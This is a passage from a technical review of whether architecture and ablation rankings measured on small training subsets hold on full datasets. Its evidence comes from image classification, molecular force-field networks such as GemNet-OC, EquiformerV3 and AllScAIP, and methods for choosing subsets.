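Each term is the loss after training on $i-1$ examples, so the sum is approximately the area under the learning curve, and the difference between two architectures is the area between their curves. If the curves never cross, the architecture with the smaller area is better at every size. On MNIST, the convolutional network beat the plain MLP by 3,310 units (about 0.055 per image), with an uncertainty of 64. Dropout improved the MLP by only 254, with an uncertainty of 60. On ImageNet, ResNet-152 beat ResNet-101 by about 37,000, with an uncertainty of up to 20,000. That lead over the whole curve is less than twice its possible uncertainty, so we can't be certain which of the two is better at any particular size.

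Judging by area can also lead to a different choice than judging by final loss. *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022) gives an example where description length strongly favours a model that uses only one input channel, because description length counts how well the models do with little data. Ordinary selection on validation data did not single out that model.

These comparisons include few architectures. The ImageNet comparison without S3TA has four networks, which form six pairs. The five NAS-Bench-101 designs form ten pairs, but they were chosen to be far apart in accuracy, which makes their order easier to keep.

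Logistic regression appears in the handwriting plots, but Bornschein and colleagues exclude it from the hypothesis. It can't be "sufficiently large" because a linear model can't represent every function, however much it is enlarged. The exclusion matters because the ranking of simple and flexible models does sometimes change as the training set grows. Viering and Loog cite a comparison of logistic regression with decision trees in which the learning curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets, with the trees ahead when data were plentiful. They also cite a comparison of logistic regression with naive Bayes, another simple classifier, in which 7 of 15 pairs of curves crossed. They suspect that deep learning also has exceptions that nobody understands yet.

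The size condition also excludes many practical comparisons. Designers often compare networks under a fixed limit on weights or computing time, because the chosen network has to run on a phone or respond within a few milliseconds. Such networks would usually improve if doubled in size, so the hypothesis doesn't cover them.

All four datasets are for image classification, and nearly all the networks that did well were convolutional. The main exception, S3TA, takes its features from a ResNet, and its learning curve followed that ResNet's. The experiments included no transformers, which tend to overtake convolutional networks as the training set grows, and no data like the molecular data Gasteiger and colleagues studied, where some design changes have different effects at different dataset sizes.

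### Later tests

A blog post, *Model Selection with Large Neural Networks and Small Data* (2020), repeated the MNIST comparison with 10 seeds and found the same order at all sizes, though with less smooth curves. With more than about 25,000 images, a ResNet-18 was only marginally better than an MLP, as one would expect if the two were approaching a common floor. The order also held when each class lost a random share of its images, anywhere from none to all. This is a mild test, because MNIST is easy and the differences between these models on it are large.

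*Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) reports a harder comparison on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet, then trained on 25 to 400 CIFAR-100 images per class. Each newer architecture, from AlexNet through VGG-16 to ResNet, had a lower error across this range. Deeper networks did not need more data than shallow ones to do well, which agrees with what Bornschein and colleagues found about network size. However, three ResNet-50 networks with combined predictions did better than a single Wide-ResNet-50 when data were scarce and worse at 400 images per class, with roughly the same total number of weights (77 and 69 million). A combination of networks isn't an architecture in the usual sense, but a researcher who chose between the two using a small subset would have picked wrongly.

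Outside image classification, *Two-step hyperparameter optimization method* (2023) reports searches over thousands of network configurations on subsets of different sizes, for a regression task with about 20 million training examples. Retraining the 50 best configurations from each search on all the data showed that a search on only 5,000 examples, 0.025% of the total, had already found top-performing architectures. This supports using a subset to draw up a shortlist, but it doesn't show that rankings hold on the full dataset, since the 50 could change order without affecting the result.

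Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026) report the clearest reversal between two convolutional networks in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*. They trained DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet101-2 to detect cancer in microscope images of lymph nodes, using 24 to 640 images for training and validation combined. At each size they ran 50 seeds with 20 data splits per seed, and measured accuracy on 244,912 other images. The table gives the accuracy lead of the better of DenseNet121 and MobileNetV2, with the signal-to-noise ratio calculated from the mean and standard deviation over seeds.

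| Images | Better network | Lead (points) | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | DenseNet121 | 2.57 | 3.08 | 0.83 |
| 80 | DenseNet121 | 0.81 | 2.34 | 0.35 |
| 240 | MobileNetV2 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| 400 | MobileNetV2 | 0.34 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 640 | MobileNetV2 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

The first four leads are statistically significant and the last is not. Each row averages 1,000 trained networks per architecture, so seed noise can't explain the reversal. The other two pairs kept their order, and WideResNet101-2 ranked last at every size.

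The experiment does not meet the conditions of the hypothesis, however. Eve and colleagues used the default learning rate instead of tuning it for each network and size. They trained for 30 passes in batches of 64, so the number of weight updates grew from about 30 at the smallest size to about 240 at the largest, whereas Bornschein and colleagues kept that number constant. The networks also started from weights trained on ImageNet. The largest network came last at every size, which suggests that the settings did not suit it. The result is evidence against the shortcut as many people use it, with default settings and short runs, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis. The experiment stops at 640 images, so the order of the two networks on the full dataset of some 295,000 images remains unknown.

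The same study shows that ordering models by expected performance can give a different result from comparing single runs. Eve and colleagues trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict the star ratings of Yelp reviews. With 3,000 reviews, BERT's average accuracy was 0.56 points higher. But XLM-RoBERTa did better in most single runs, and BERT came first for only 24% of the seeds. XLM-RoBERTa had the lower average because it occasionally failed badly. When each seed's results were averaged over 20 data splits, BERT came first for 56% of the seeds. Before asking whether the order changes with more data, researchers have to decide whether they mean the order by average accuracy or the order in a typical single run.

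Evidence also supports the condition about the distribution. *FEAR* (2021), a paper on ranking architectures with little compute, cites work by Tuggener and colleagues from the same year, in which architectures that did well on ImageNet did not necessarily do well on other image datasets. For some datasets, the ranking was negatively correlated with the ImageNet ranking. A small dataset on a related subject therefore can't replace a random subset of the full dataset.

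*Strategies and impact of learning curve estimation for CNN-based image classification* (2023) treats the idea that architectures keep the same order at every training-set size as an assumption to check. As in the work of Cortes and colleagues, the method fits curves to small training runs, here to find where the curves cross before choosing which network to train on the full dataset. The small runs use compute that could instead go to training more of the candidates on the full data.

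The condition about the interpolation threshold becomes harder to meet as datasets grow. Nakkiran and colleagues note that the best image networks trained on 300 million or a billion images were too small to fit all their training data, as are large language models trained on internet text. They add that ResNet-101 is competitive both on a billion images and on the 50,000 of CIFAR-10, so a good architecture can stay good across the threshold. But that is one successful design, and the ranking hypothesis doesn't cover the order of architectures once the dataset is too large for the networks to fit.

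## Do single design changes have the same effect on a subset and on the full data?

Bornschein and colleagues compared whole architectures, but most design work tests whether one change to a working network lowers its error. The differences are usually small, and a subset is only useful if it shows correctly whether each change helps or hurts. Gasteiger and colleagues tested this for GemNet-OC by trying the same model changes on the full Open Catalyst data and on eight smaller datasets. Many changes that helped on one dataset hurt on another, and only a random sample of two million examples came close to reproducing the results on the full data.

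### The task

GemNet-OC takes an arrangement of atoms, described by the element and position of each one, and predicts the energy $E$ of the arrangement and the force on every atom. Physics links the two. The force on atom $n$, at position $x_n$, points in the direction in which moving the atom lowers the energy fastest:

$$F_n = -\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_n}.$$

Chemists normally compute these quantities with density functional theory, a quantum-mechanical method that can take hours or days, while a trained network takes a fraction of a second. To find out how a molecule settles on the surface of a catalyst, they compute the forces, move the atoms slightly along them and repeat until the forces are close to zero. This procedure is called a relaxation, and each step can serve as a training example. OC20 contains about 1.2 million relaxations, according to *EquiformerV3* (Liao, Hoffman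 and colleagues, 2026), which describes a newer network for the same task. Successive steps of a relaxation are very similar, so the 134 million training examples include many near-duplicates.

During training, GemNet-OC's weights change so as to reduce a weighted sum of the two kinds of error. With hats for predictions and $N$ for the number of atoms, the sum is

$$L = |\hat{E} - E| + \frac{100}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \lVert \hat{F}_n - F_n \rVert.$$

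The factor of 100 puts most of the weight on the forces. Gasteiger and colleagues also judged each design change mainly by the average force error.

### Eighteen changes on nine datasets

Most published progress on such networks came from small benchmarks, because these need little compute. To find out why results on them might not carry over, Gasteiger and colleagues separated four properties in which molecular datasets differ:

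- Chemical diversity is the number of different elements.
- System size is the number of atoms per example.
- Dataset size is the number of examples.
- Domain shift is how far the test examples differ from the training examples.

Two of the nine datasets, MD17 and COLL, are standard small benchmarks. The part of MD17 that Gasteiger and colleagues used contains configurations of a single aspirin molecule, and COLL contains small molecules colliding with one another. The other seven are OC20 and six subsets of it. OC-Rb and OC-Sn are chemically narrow subsets, named after rubidium and tin, and OC-sub30 contains only small systems. OC-200k and OC-2M are uniform random samples of 200,000 and 2 million examples. OC-XS combines several restrictions. To study domain shift, Gasteiger and colleagues tested the trained networks on several validation sets, some with relaxations like those in the training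 set and others with molecules or catalysts that the training set lacked.

Nine of the 18 changes alter how the network represents distances, angles and neighbourhoods, and the other nine remove a component. Gasteiger and colleagues also varied the network's width and depth. For each change they report the relative improvement in force error,

$$I = \frac{\text{MAE}_{\text{GemNet-OC}}}{\text{MAE}_{\text{changed}}} - 1,$$

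where MAE is the mean absolute error. If the unaltered network has an error of 18 and the changed one an error of 20, the improvement is −10%.

The 68% confidence intervals come from the spread of the unaltered network's five runs, because each changed version had only one run. Even if none of the 18 changes had any effect on any of the nine datasets, about 50 of the 162 results would fall outside intervals that narrow. Individual small effects are therefore weak evidence. Effects that are larger or that recur on similar datasets are more reliable.

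### Changes that reversed

The clearest reversal concerns the way the network represents the distance $d$ between two atoms. A single number is hard for a network to work with, so designers expand it into a list of numbers, one for each of a set of functions. GemNet-OC uses 128 Gaussian functions,

$$g_k(d) = \exp\left(-\frac{(d-\mu_k)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

each of which gives a large value only near its own distance $\mu_k$. The original GemNet used Bessel functions. In their simplest form, and up to a constant factor, these are

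$$b_k(d) = \frac{\sin(k\pi d/c)}{d},$$

where $c$ is the distance beyond which the network ignores other atoms. Each Bessel function is a wave that extends over the whole range.

Versions with 6 or 32 Bessel functions did substantially better than the Gaussians on aspirin, OC-Rb, OC-Sn and OC-XS, all of which have low chemical diversity, but the Gaussians did better on OC20. A designer who worked only on aspirin would have kept the Bessel functions and made the final network worse.

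The effects of width and depth also reversed between small and large datasets. On aspirin, a narrow and shallow network did best. COLL, OC-200k and OC-sub30 also had their lowest errors at a small width, though the differences were slight, while the largest datasets gained most from larger networks. Gasteiger and colleagues had expected larger networks to do better everywhere, because all their settings had far more weights than needed to fit the training data. Larger networks did worse mostly on datasets that had few examples for their complexity and a validation set unlike the training set. Similarly, enlarging the smaller projections inside the network helped slightly on OC20 and hurt on almost every smaller dataset.

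Several components helped on some datasets and hurt on others. GemNet-OC adds three kinds of message passing, or routes for information through the network, to its predecessor: from atom to atom, from atoms to the edges between pairs of atoms, and from edges to atoms. Their effects ranged from significantly negative to significantly positive across datasets. On OC20 they made little or no difference to the final error on familiar kinds of material but helped on unfamiliar ones, and the two routes that involve edges also made training converge faster. Three smaller additions, which change how the network uses its description of each atom and combines its outputs, had no effect or a small positive one on most datasets but made results much worse on COLL. GemNet's scaling factors, constants that keep the numbers inside the network at a stable size, also had inconsistent effects, but Gasteiger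 and colleagues kept them because they stabilise early training.

The last reversal is a training failure. A network can predict forces directly, or it can predict only the energy and obtain the forces by differentiating it with backpropagation, which guarantees that the predicted forces conserve energy. Differentiation worked well on aspirin and COLL. On OC20, training with it failed numerically, often very early, so Gasteiger and colleagues had no final error to report. This shows that the method failed under their training procedure, not that it gives worse forces when training succeeds.

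### Changes that kept their effect

Quadruplet interactions, in which the network uses the angles among groups of four atoms, and symmetric message passing, which reuses a computed message for both directions along an edge, had some of the most consistent effects across datasets. A designer could have decided on either from a small dataset. The number of neighbours included in the quadruplets hardly mattered on any dataset. Increasing it from 8 to 20 improved results slightly and made training about 20% slower.

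Simplifying the angular functions also had the same effect across datasets. GemNet describes angles with spherical harmonics, and GemNet-OC replaces them with products of Legendre polynomials, which need less computation. The two kinds of function did equally well on all the datasets.

Changing which atoms exchange information mostly had effects in the same direction across datasets, but their sizes differed greatly. One exception, due to system size, is that models did much better on aspirin and COLL when every atom was a neighbour of every other, which happens with a cutoff of 12 ångströms because the molecules are so small. On OC20, connecting each atom to its 30 nearest neighbours worked better than connecting all atoms within a fixed distance, because atomic spacing varies so much between materials.

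### Two million examples and 200,000

Gasteiger and colleagues ranked the versions of the network by force error on each dataset and computed Kendall's tau between the rankings. They left out the batch-size experiments, where the best setting depends on the dataset. The table gives each dataset's tau with the OC20 ranking, which uses validation relaxations similar to those in the training data, and the approximate share of pairs of versions that change order.

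| Dataset | Contents | Tau with OC20 | Pairs in opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC-2M | 2 million random examples | 0.60 | 20% |
| OC-Rb | chemically narrow (rubidium) | 0.46 | 27% |
| OC-sub30 | small systems | 0.38 | 31% |
| OC-200k | 200,000 random examples | 0.30 | 35% |
| COLL | colliding small molecules | 0.30 | 35% |
| OC-XS | several restrictions combined | 0.07 | 47% |
| OC-Sn | chemically narrow (tin) | zero or negative | half or more |
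| MD17 | one aspirin molecule | zero or negative | half or more |

Results on the aspirin molecule, a common benchmark for such networks, predicted how versions of GemNet-OC would rank on the full data no better than chance. OC-2M was the best predictor of the eight datasets, and Gasteiger and colleagues recommend it for developing models. But one pair of versions in five changed order between OC-2M and the full data, which is a lot for a dataset meant for judging single components.

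They attribute the success of OC-2M to uniform sampling, which preserves the mix of elements and system sizes and the difficulty of the test. OC-200k is also a uniform sample, so uniform sampling is not enough when the sample is too small. The near-duplicates may explain part of this. OC-2M averages more than one step per relaxation in OC20, while OC-200k averages well under one and so leaves out most relaxations. A network trained on OC-200k has to generalise across materials from far fewer separate cases, which is also the situation in which larger networks did worse.

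Chemical narrowness alone does not predict how well a subset agrees with the full data. OC-Rb and OC-Sn are both chemically narrow, but OC-Rb had the second-highest tau in the table and OC-Sn had one of the lowest.

A random subset is only useful if another random subset would give similar results. Gasteiger and colleagues trained GemNet-OC on five separate samples of two million examples each, and the force errors had a standard deviation of 0.9%. The unaltered network's error therefore depends very little on which sample is used. They did not repeat the ablations on the five samples, so the stability of the ranking is less certain. The difference between two runs on separate samples would have a standard deviation of about 1.3%, and a component whose true effect is 1% could easily appear to help on one sample and hurt on another.

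### Which validation set?

The choice of validation set affects the ranking almost as much as the choice of training set. On OC20, ranking the same trained networks by error on familiar materials and by error on unfamiliar ones gave two rankings with a tau of 0.66, compared with 0.60 between the OC-2M and OC20 rankings.

For networks meant to work on new catalysts, validating on unfamiliar materials gives a ranking closer to the full-data one, with no extra training. When networks trained on OC-2M were ranked on familiar materials, the ranking agreed poorly with the full-data ranking on unfamiliar materials, with a tau of 0.38. Ranking the same networks on unfamiliar materials raised tau to 0.58. The ranking on unfamiliar materials also predicted the full-data ranking on familiar materials as well as the ranking on familiar materials did, with a tau of 0.60.

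Gasteiger and colleagues tested the OC-XS networks on new relaxations, on unfamiliar materials and on held-out steps from the relaxations used for training. GemNet-OC's force errors were 16.0, 99.1 and 3.2 thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström respectively. More surprisingly, the ranking on held-out steps, by far the easiest test, agreed best with OC20, with a tau of 0.40 against 0.07 for new relaxations. This may be because OC20 is so large that it contains close relatives of most of its validation structures, so predicting those is more like filling in the missing steps of a known relaxation. Gasteiger and colleagues conclude more broadly that a small dataset should match the full one in difficulty as well as in content.

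Gasteiger and colleagues also tried stopping training early on the full OC20 data, after as many examples as an average OC-2M run processes. This predicted the final ranking about as well as OC-2M did, for the same compute. They still advise against stopping early, because some effects reverse late in training. On OC20, the Bessel functions were ahead at first and fell behind only as training converged, whereas their results on OC-2M were more consistent throughout.

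### Does this refute the ranking hypothesis?

Many pairs of networks changed order, but not all of these reversals contradict the hypothesis of Bornschein and colleagues, which only covers datasets drawn from the same distribution. This excludes aspirin, COLL and the four subsets chosen by chemistry or size. The Bessel functions did well on chemically narrow data, so their reversal is compatible with the hypothesis. Only OC-200k and OC-2M test it, and 35% of pairs were in the opposite order on OC-200k and 20% on OC-2M.

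Those percentages are too high to dismiss but hard to interpret, because the experiment did not meet the other conditions. Gasteiger and colleagues used one base configuration everywhere, with a learning rate of 0.001, instead of tuning the learning rate for each network and training-set size. They adapted mainly the batch size, which ranged from 1 for aspirin to 128 for OC20, though aspirin and COLL also had a different schedule for lowering the learning rate. Removing a component can change the best learning rate, so some versions may have ranked low because the settings suited them badly. The experiment also did not meet the size condition, since larger networks still did better on OC20 and the standard GemNet-OC was therefore not yet large enough for the hypothesis to apply.

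Part of the full-data ranking is probably noise, because many of the changes had almost no effect on OC20 and each changed version had a single run. Without repeated runs, the noise ceiling for tau, meaning the highest value the noise allows, is unknown. If the ceiling is about 0.6, OC-2M ranks the changes nearly as well as possible, but if it is 0.9, OC-2M makes many real mistakes.

However, noise in the full-data ranking cannot explain why OC-200k agreed with it so much less than OC-2M did, since both were compared with the same ranking. Either the runs on OC-200k were much noisier or the smaller sample favoured different designs. The results on width support the second explanation. Narrower networks did best on OC-200k, while wider ones improved results on OC20. By contrast, extra width did not hurt the ResNets that Bornschein and colleagues trained on small parts of ImageNet. If hyperparameters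 are the same for all dataset sizes, as they are in most groups' ablations, there is little reason to expect the ranking from a very small molecular sample to hold.

### The two-million split since 2022

Ablations of later networks still used the two-million split. *EquiformerV2* (2023) reports its ablations on that split and its main results on the full training set, with and without additional data from molecular dynamics. The full-data runs also used a larger batch size, 256 or 512 instead of 64, and some used a different weight for the energy error in the loss.

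The results for its successor depend heavily on the split. Liao and colleagues added their changes to EquiformerV2 one after another and trained each version on the two million examples. The first four rows of the table show how each change affected the force error.

| Change | Force error before | Force error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared normalisation for all features | 19.73 | 19.28 | 2.3% |
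| Larger feedforward layers | 19.28 | 18.96 | 1.7% |
| Smooth cutoff in the attention | 18.96 | 18.82 | 0.7% |
| New activation function | 18.82 | 18.15 | 3.6% |
| All four together | 19.73 | 18.15 | 8.0% |

If these networks vary as much between runs as GemNet-OC did between samples, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of 1.3%. The effect of the smooth cutoff is then well within the noise, and that of the larger feedforward layers is not far outside it. The new activation function is the only single change with an effect clearly larger than the noise, though the four changes together are a clear improvement. Liao and colleagues call the effect of the smooth cutoff neutral (it raised the energy error slightly) and kept it because it makes the predicted energy vary smoothly as atoms move, which simulations need. The noise estimate is only a rough guide, since all their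 versions trained on the same two million examples.

They then trained the finished network, EquiformerV3, on Open Materials 2024 (OMat24), which has more than 110 million examples. OMat24 contains crystals, while OC20 contains molecules on surfaces, and their reference calculations use different approximations. The tau of 0.60 measured how well a random sample of OC20 predicts results on OC20, so it is little evidence about whether the same choices are best for crystals. EquiformerV3 did very well on OMat24, with lower force errors than larger earlier networks, so the design as a whole transferred, but this does not show that each of its components did.

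The same gap arises with the Open Catalyst project's next dataset. *The Open Catalyst 2022 (OC22) Dataset and Challenges for Oxide Electrocatalysts* (Tran, Lan and colleagues, 2022) describes 9.85 million calculations on oxides, a class of material that OC20 left out. OC22 also used different quantum-mechanical settings. By the argument about chemical diversity, a component chosen on two million OC20 examples needs a separate check on OC22.

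Groups working with newer datasets have adopted new subsets. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) compares models on 1, 2 and 4 million examples from Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), at most 4% of its roughly 102 million. *Mixture of experts architectures for machine learning interatomic potentials* (2026) instead trains every model for one million steps on OMol25, OMat24 and a version of the catalyst data called OC20M. A run with a fixed number of steps can stop before the designs reach their final ranking.

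### A repeat on 102 million molecules

The closest thing to a recheck is in *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs*, where Qu, Wood and colleagues (2026) ran the same ablations on a subset of 4 million examples from OMol25 and on all 102 million. Their network, AllScAIP, is a machine-learning interatomic potential (MLIP), the same general kind of network as GemNet-OC. It predicts energies and forces using attention, an operation in which each element of the input draws on the others with weights that the network computes.

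AllScAIP has three optional components. An angle encoding supplies the directions between neighbouring atoms, and a distance encoding supplies the distances between atoms. All-to-all attention lets all atoms exchange information, however far apart they are. The table shows results for a version with 85 million weights. Energy errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per atom, and force errors are in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström.

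| Version | Energy, 4 million | Energy, 102 million | Force, 4 million | Force, 102 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 1.16 | 0.67 | 6.88 | 5.10 |
| No angle encoding | 1.22 | 0.73 | 7.60 | 5.51 |
| No distance encoding | 1.30 | 0.72 | 7.10 | 5.13 |
| Neither encoding | 1.25 | 0.64 | 7.55 | 5.23 |
| Neither encoding, no all-to-all attention | 1.72 | 0.96 | 8.48 | 6.15 |

The five versions rank in the same order by force error on both datasets, so tau is 1. When they are ranked by energy error, three of the ten pairs change order and tau is 0.4. The version without either encoding was third on the subset and first on the full data. Together, the two encodings lowered the energy error on the subset of 4 million examples and raised it on the full 102 million.

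The last two rows show that all-to-all attention cut the energy error by a similar amount at both sizes, 27% on the subset and 33% on the full data. A subset was enough to show that it helps, as it was for the quadruplet interactions in GemNet-OC.

AllScAIP ran simulations 3.6 times as fast without the encodings. On the subset, removing them raised the force error by 10%, which looks serious. On the full data, it raised the force error by only 2.5% and lowered the energy error, which many users would accept for the extra speed. The subset ranked the two versions in the same order by force error as the full data did, but it was misleading about whether the encodings were worth having.

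The result also depends on the size of the network. In a version with 35 million weights, removing both encodings raised the force error by 9% on both datasets, and the energy error by 20% on the subset and 15% on the full data. Someone who ran the ablation with a small network on the full data would have kept the encodings, so testing on all the data can still lead to the wrong choice if the network is much smaller than the final one.

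The reversal in energy errors may not be reliable, because the versions differ by only 0.03 and Qu and colleagues report one number for each, with no measure of run-to-run variation. They also note that a bug in their software made the energy errors per atom look consistently worse for all models. The trend is more convincing than any single comparison, because the benefit of the encodings shrank for both forces and energies as the amount of data grew.

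The subset had 4% of the data but again took a larger share of the compute, about 31%. Training ran for 80 passes over the subset's 4 million examples and 10 passes over the full 102 million, which is 320 million examples processed against 1,020 million.

Qu and colleagues also compared GemNet-OC with three versions of eSEN, a network that builds rotational symmetry into its features. The four networks kept their order on both energies and forces when the training set grew from 4 to 102 million examples. On the subset, the small eSEN that obtained forces by differentiating the energy had a 15% lower force error than the small eSEN that predicted forces directly. On the full data, its force error was 17% lower.

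That is the opposite of what happened with GemNet-OC on OC20, where training with differentiated forces broke down. Liao and colleagues also used differentiated forces on a very large dataset, OMat24. They first trained EquiformerV3 to predict forces directly, then switched to differentiating the energy for a final stage of training, which lowered the force error of their larger network from 43.1 to 41.6. GemNet-OC's failure in 2022 therefore came at least partly from the network and the way it was trained, and a group that had ruled out differentiated forces for all large datasets would have missed this improvement.

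Researchers agree less on whether built-in symmetry still matters as datasets grow. A network is equivariant if rotating the atoms always rotates its predicted forces with them. AllScAIP has no such guarantee, but after training on the 102 million examples, its forces rotated almost perfectly with the atoms (cosine similarity 0.9999, compared with 0.68 before training). Qu and colleagues conclude that large networks can learn such structure from enough data. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) concludes nearly the opposite, that equivariance matters more as networks and datasets grow. It reports that error falls as a power of data, network size or compute, with an exponent that depends on the architecture. If so, the ratio of two architectures' errors changes steadily with the size of the training set, and a small subset would understate the advantage of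 the equivariant one.

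## How should the subset be chosen?

Even on OC-2M, the random sample that Gasteiger and colleagues recommend, one pair of networks in five was ranked in the wrong order. A more carefully chosen subset of the same size might do better. Researchers have tried matching the proportions of the full dataset, picking the examples that best separate good candidates from bad ones, dropping whole classes, and generating artificial examples. Drawing a random sample takes almost no effort, so each of these methods is worthwhile only if it preserves the ranking better than a random sample of the same size.

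### Matching the full dataset

A random sample has roughly the same make-up as the full dataset, but by chance it can contain too many or too few examples of a rare kind. Stratified sampling prevents this by fixing the share of each kind in advance. *HoughNet* (Samet, Hicsonmez and Akbas, 2021) used it on COCO, a standard dataset for object detection, in which a network draws a box around each object in a photograph and names it. The paper introduced a new detector, and the subset allowed ablations to be run with less compute.

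COCO minitrain is a subset of 25,000 images, about 20% of the full COCO training set, with about 184,000 objects in 80 categories. The images are a random sample, chosen to match the full set as closely as possible in three ways: each category's share of the objects, the ratio of small, medium and large objects overall, and that ratio within each category. Object size matters because detectors differ in how well they find small objects.

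To check the subset, Samet and colleagues trained six detectors on it and on the full training set, then scored all the models on the same validation images using AP50 and AP. AP50 counts a predicted box as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least 50%, and AP averages over increasingly strict overlap requirements. Pearson's r between the subset scores and the full-data scores was 0.92 for AP50 and 0.74 for AP.

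Six detectors are too few to show how good the subset is. By Fisher's method, the 95% interval for the AP correlation of 0.74 runs from −0.18 to 0.97, which is compatible with the subset being no help at all. The interval for AP50 runs from 0.43 to 0.99, so some agreement is almost certain, but it could be weak or nearly perfect. The experiment also has no random sample of 25,000 images for comparison, so it can't show whether matching the proportions helped.

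Samet and colleagues then used the subset to settle details of their own detector, which combines evidence from rings of pixels around each location. On COCO minitrain, a version with three rings had an AP of 24.8 and a version with five rings had 24.6. On the full data, with a slightly different base network, three rings had 37.2 and five had 37.3. The order reversed, but both differences are so small that they are probably noise. They kept both versions, since the one with three rings is more than four times as fast.

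### Choosing examples that separate the candidates

If every candidate network classifies an image correctly, that image does nothing to show which network is better. The same is true of an image that they all get wrong. Park (2021), in *Data Proxy Generation for Fast and Efficient Neural Architecture Search*, a method first circulated in 2019, builds a subset from this idea. It starts by training just two networks on the full dataset, the largest and the smallest among the candidates, and uses them to give each image in the test or validation set a weight:

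- 6 if only the network with the better overall accuracy classifies the image correctly
- 2 if both networks classify it correctly
- 1 if both get it wrong
- 1 if only the worse network gets it right

Each training image then gets the weight of the test image it most resembles, and the method draws the subset with probabilities proportional to the weights. Images that both networks get wrong keep a small weight because training needs some ordinary variety.

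Park tested the method on 12 variants of ResNet-20 and 12 variants of EfficientNet-B0, another convolutional network. Park does not name the correlation coefficient, but recomputing it from the EfficientNet accuracies shows that it is Pearson's r. The last two columns of the table show how many of the 66 pairs of variants changed order, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Variants and dataset | Subset | r, random | r, weighted | Pairs reversed, random | Pairs reversed, weighted |
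|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.976 | 0.972 | 3 | 2 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5% | 0.922 | 0.965 | 8 | 4 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 10% | 0.955 | 0.975 | 6 | 2 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-10 | 10% | 0.171 | 0.612 | 27 | 20 |

With 10% of CIFAR-10, random choice was as good as weighting for the ResNet-20 variants. Weighting helped more in the other three cases, and in all four the variant that ranked first on the weighted subset was also the best on the full data. In three cases the variant that ranked first on the random subset was not the best, though choosing it lost only 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points of accuracy.

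The EfficientNet result looks like the strongest evidence for weighting, but with 12 variants the 95% intervals are wide, at −0.45 to 0.68 for random choice and 0.06 to 0.88 for weighting. Even the weighted subset reversed 30% of the pairs. Park blames the low agreement on the depth of the network, which does not train well from scratch on CIFAR-10. Noise could also reorder the EfficientNet variants more easily, because they differed by at most 2.9 percentage points on the full CIFAR-10 dataset, compared with 8.0 for the ResNet-20 variants.

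The method gives more weight to images that separate a large network from a small one, so it should help most when the candidates differ mainly in size and may not help to choose between two designs of the same size. Using the same images to set the weights and score the candidates will make the agreement look somewhat better than it is.

### Selecting again at every pass

In *ASP*, Yao, Liao and colleagues (2023) choose a new subset for each pass through the data instead of fixing one in advance. Their method records the importance of each image and is more likely to select important ones. An image left out for several passes gradually becomes more likely to be selected again.

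They compared several measures of an image's importance, including its loss, the size of the weight change it would cause, how often the network forgets its correct class, and the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the network is unsure. A mixture worked best, relying mostly on random choice early in training, on forgetting and weight changes in the middle, and on loss and entropy at the end.

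To see whether this preserved a ranking, Yao and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with 36 combinations of hyperparameters: two settings for label smoothing, three learning rates, three probabilities of flipping an image and two values of momentum. The table gives Kendall's tau between the ranking of these combinations with partial data and their ranking with all of it.

| Share of data per pass, on average | Random choice | Mixture |
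|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| 85% | 0.64 | 0.77 |

Agreement was far from perfect even with 85% of the data. Leaving out 15% of the images should hardly change which settings are best, so most of the disagreement there is probably seed noise between settings with similar accuracy. If seed noise limits tau to about 0.75 to 0.8, the mixture was already close to that limit with 30% of the data, and random choice at 10% was better than it looks from its tau of 0.52.

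These results don't carry over directly to training subsets or to architectures. Yao and colleagues ranked hyperparameters for a single architecture, and their networks trained on the whole dataset. The share of images used per pass started at 100% and fell towards zero, averaging the share given in the table, such as 10%. The random version therefore amounts to a shorter run on all of the data. This saves computation but avoids the main difficulty with a subset, which is that the network never trains on most of the examples.

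They also tested the method in neural architecture search, using DARTS, which puts all the candidate operations into one network and learns how much to rely on each. With 10% of the data per pass, the search found a design that reached 97.3% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 after full training. Choosing the data at random gave 96.8%, and searching on all the data gave 97.0% but took ten times as much compute. These results show how good the chosen design is, but not whether the search ranked the other designs correctly.

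### A different subset for each architecture

A subset that suits one architecture may not suit another, so Jain, Nandy and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Data Subset Selection to Generalize Training Across Models*, choose a separate one for each. For an architecture $m$ with weights $\theta$, they look for the subset $S$ of a given size that minimises

$$\sum_{i \in S} \ell(m_\theta(x_i), y_i) - \lambda\, D(S),$$

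where $\ell$ is the loss on example $i$, $D(S)$ measures how varied the subset is, and $\lambda$ sets how much variety counts. The result is a varied set of examples that the network finds easy.

Solving this directly would mean training every candidate, so Jain and colleagues train a predictor instead. They first train 250 networks from the NAS-Bench-101 catalogue on the full data. The predictor, itself a neural network, learns from these to predict a new architecture's output for each training image from a graph of the architecture's operations. The predicted outputs then determine the subset, so the new architecture doesn't have to be trained first.

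The method is designed to bring each network close to its full-data accuracy, not to rank networks correctly. Very different architectures got very different subsets. On CIFAR-10, only 8% of the images in at least one of two such subsets were in both. An architecture could therefore rank higher just because it got a more helpful subset.

Jain and colleagues checked rankings by comparing the 15 best architectures on the subsets with the 15 best on the full data. One of the two versions of their method usually did better than facility location, a standard way to pick representative examples, but neither version was consistently better than the other.

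They also ran DARTS on their subsets of CIFAR-10. With 10% of the data, the final design had a test error of 2.82%, compared with 3.02% for random subsets and 2.78% for the full data. With 40%, it was 2.68%, better than the full data. They call the gain statistically significant, with standard errors of about 0.17 points. But that is what the binomial formula gives for 10,000 test images at these error rates. It leaves out the variation between searches, so a gain of 0.2 points could easily be luck.

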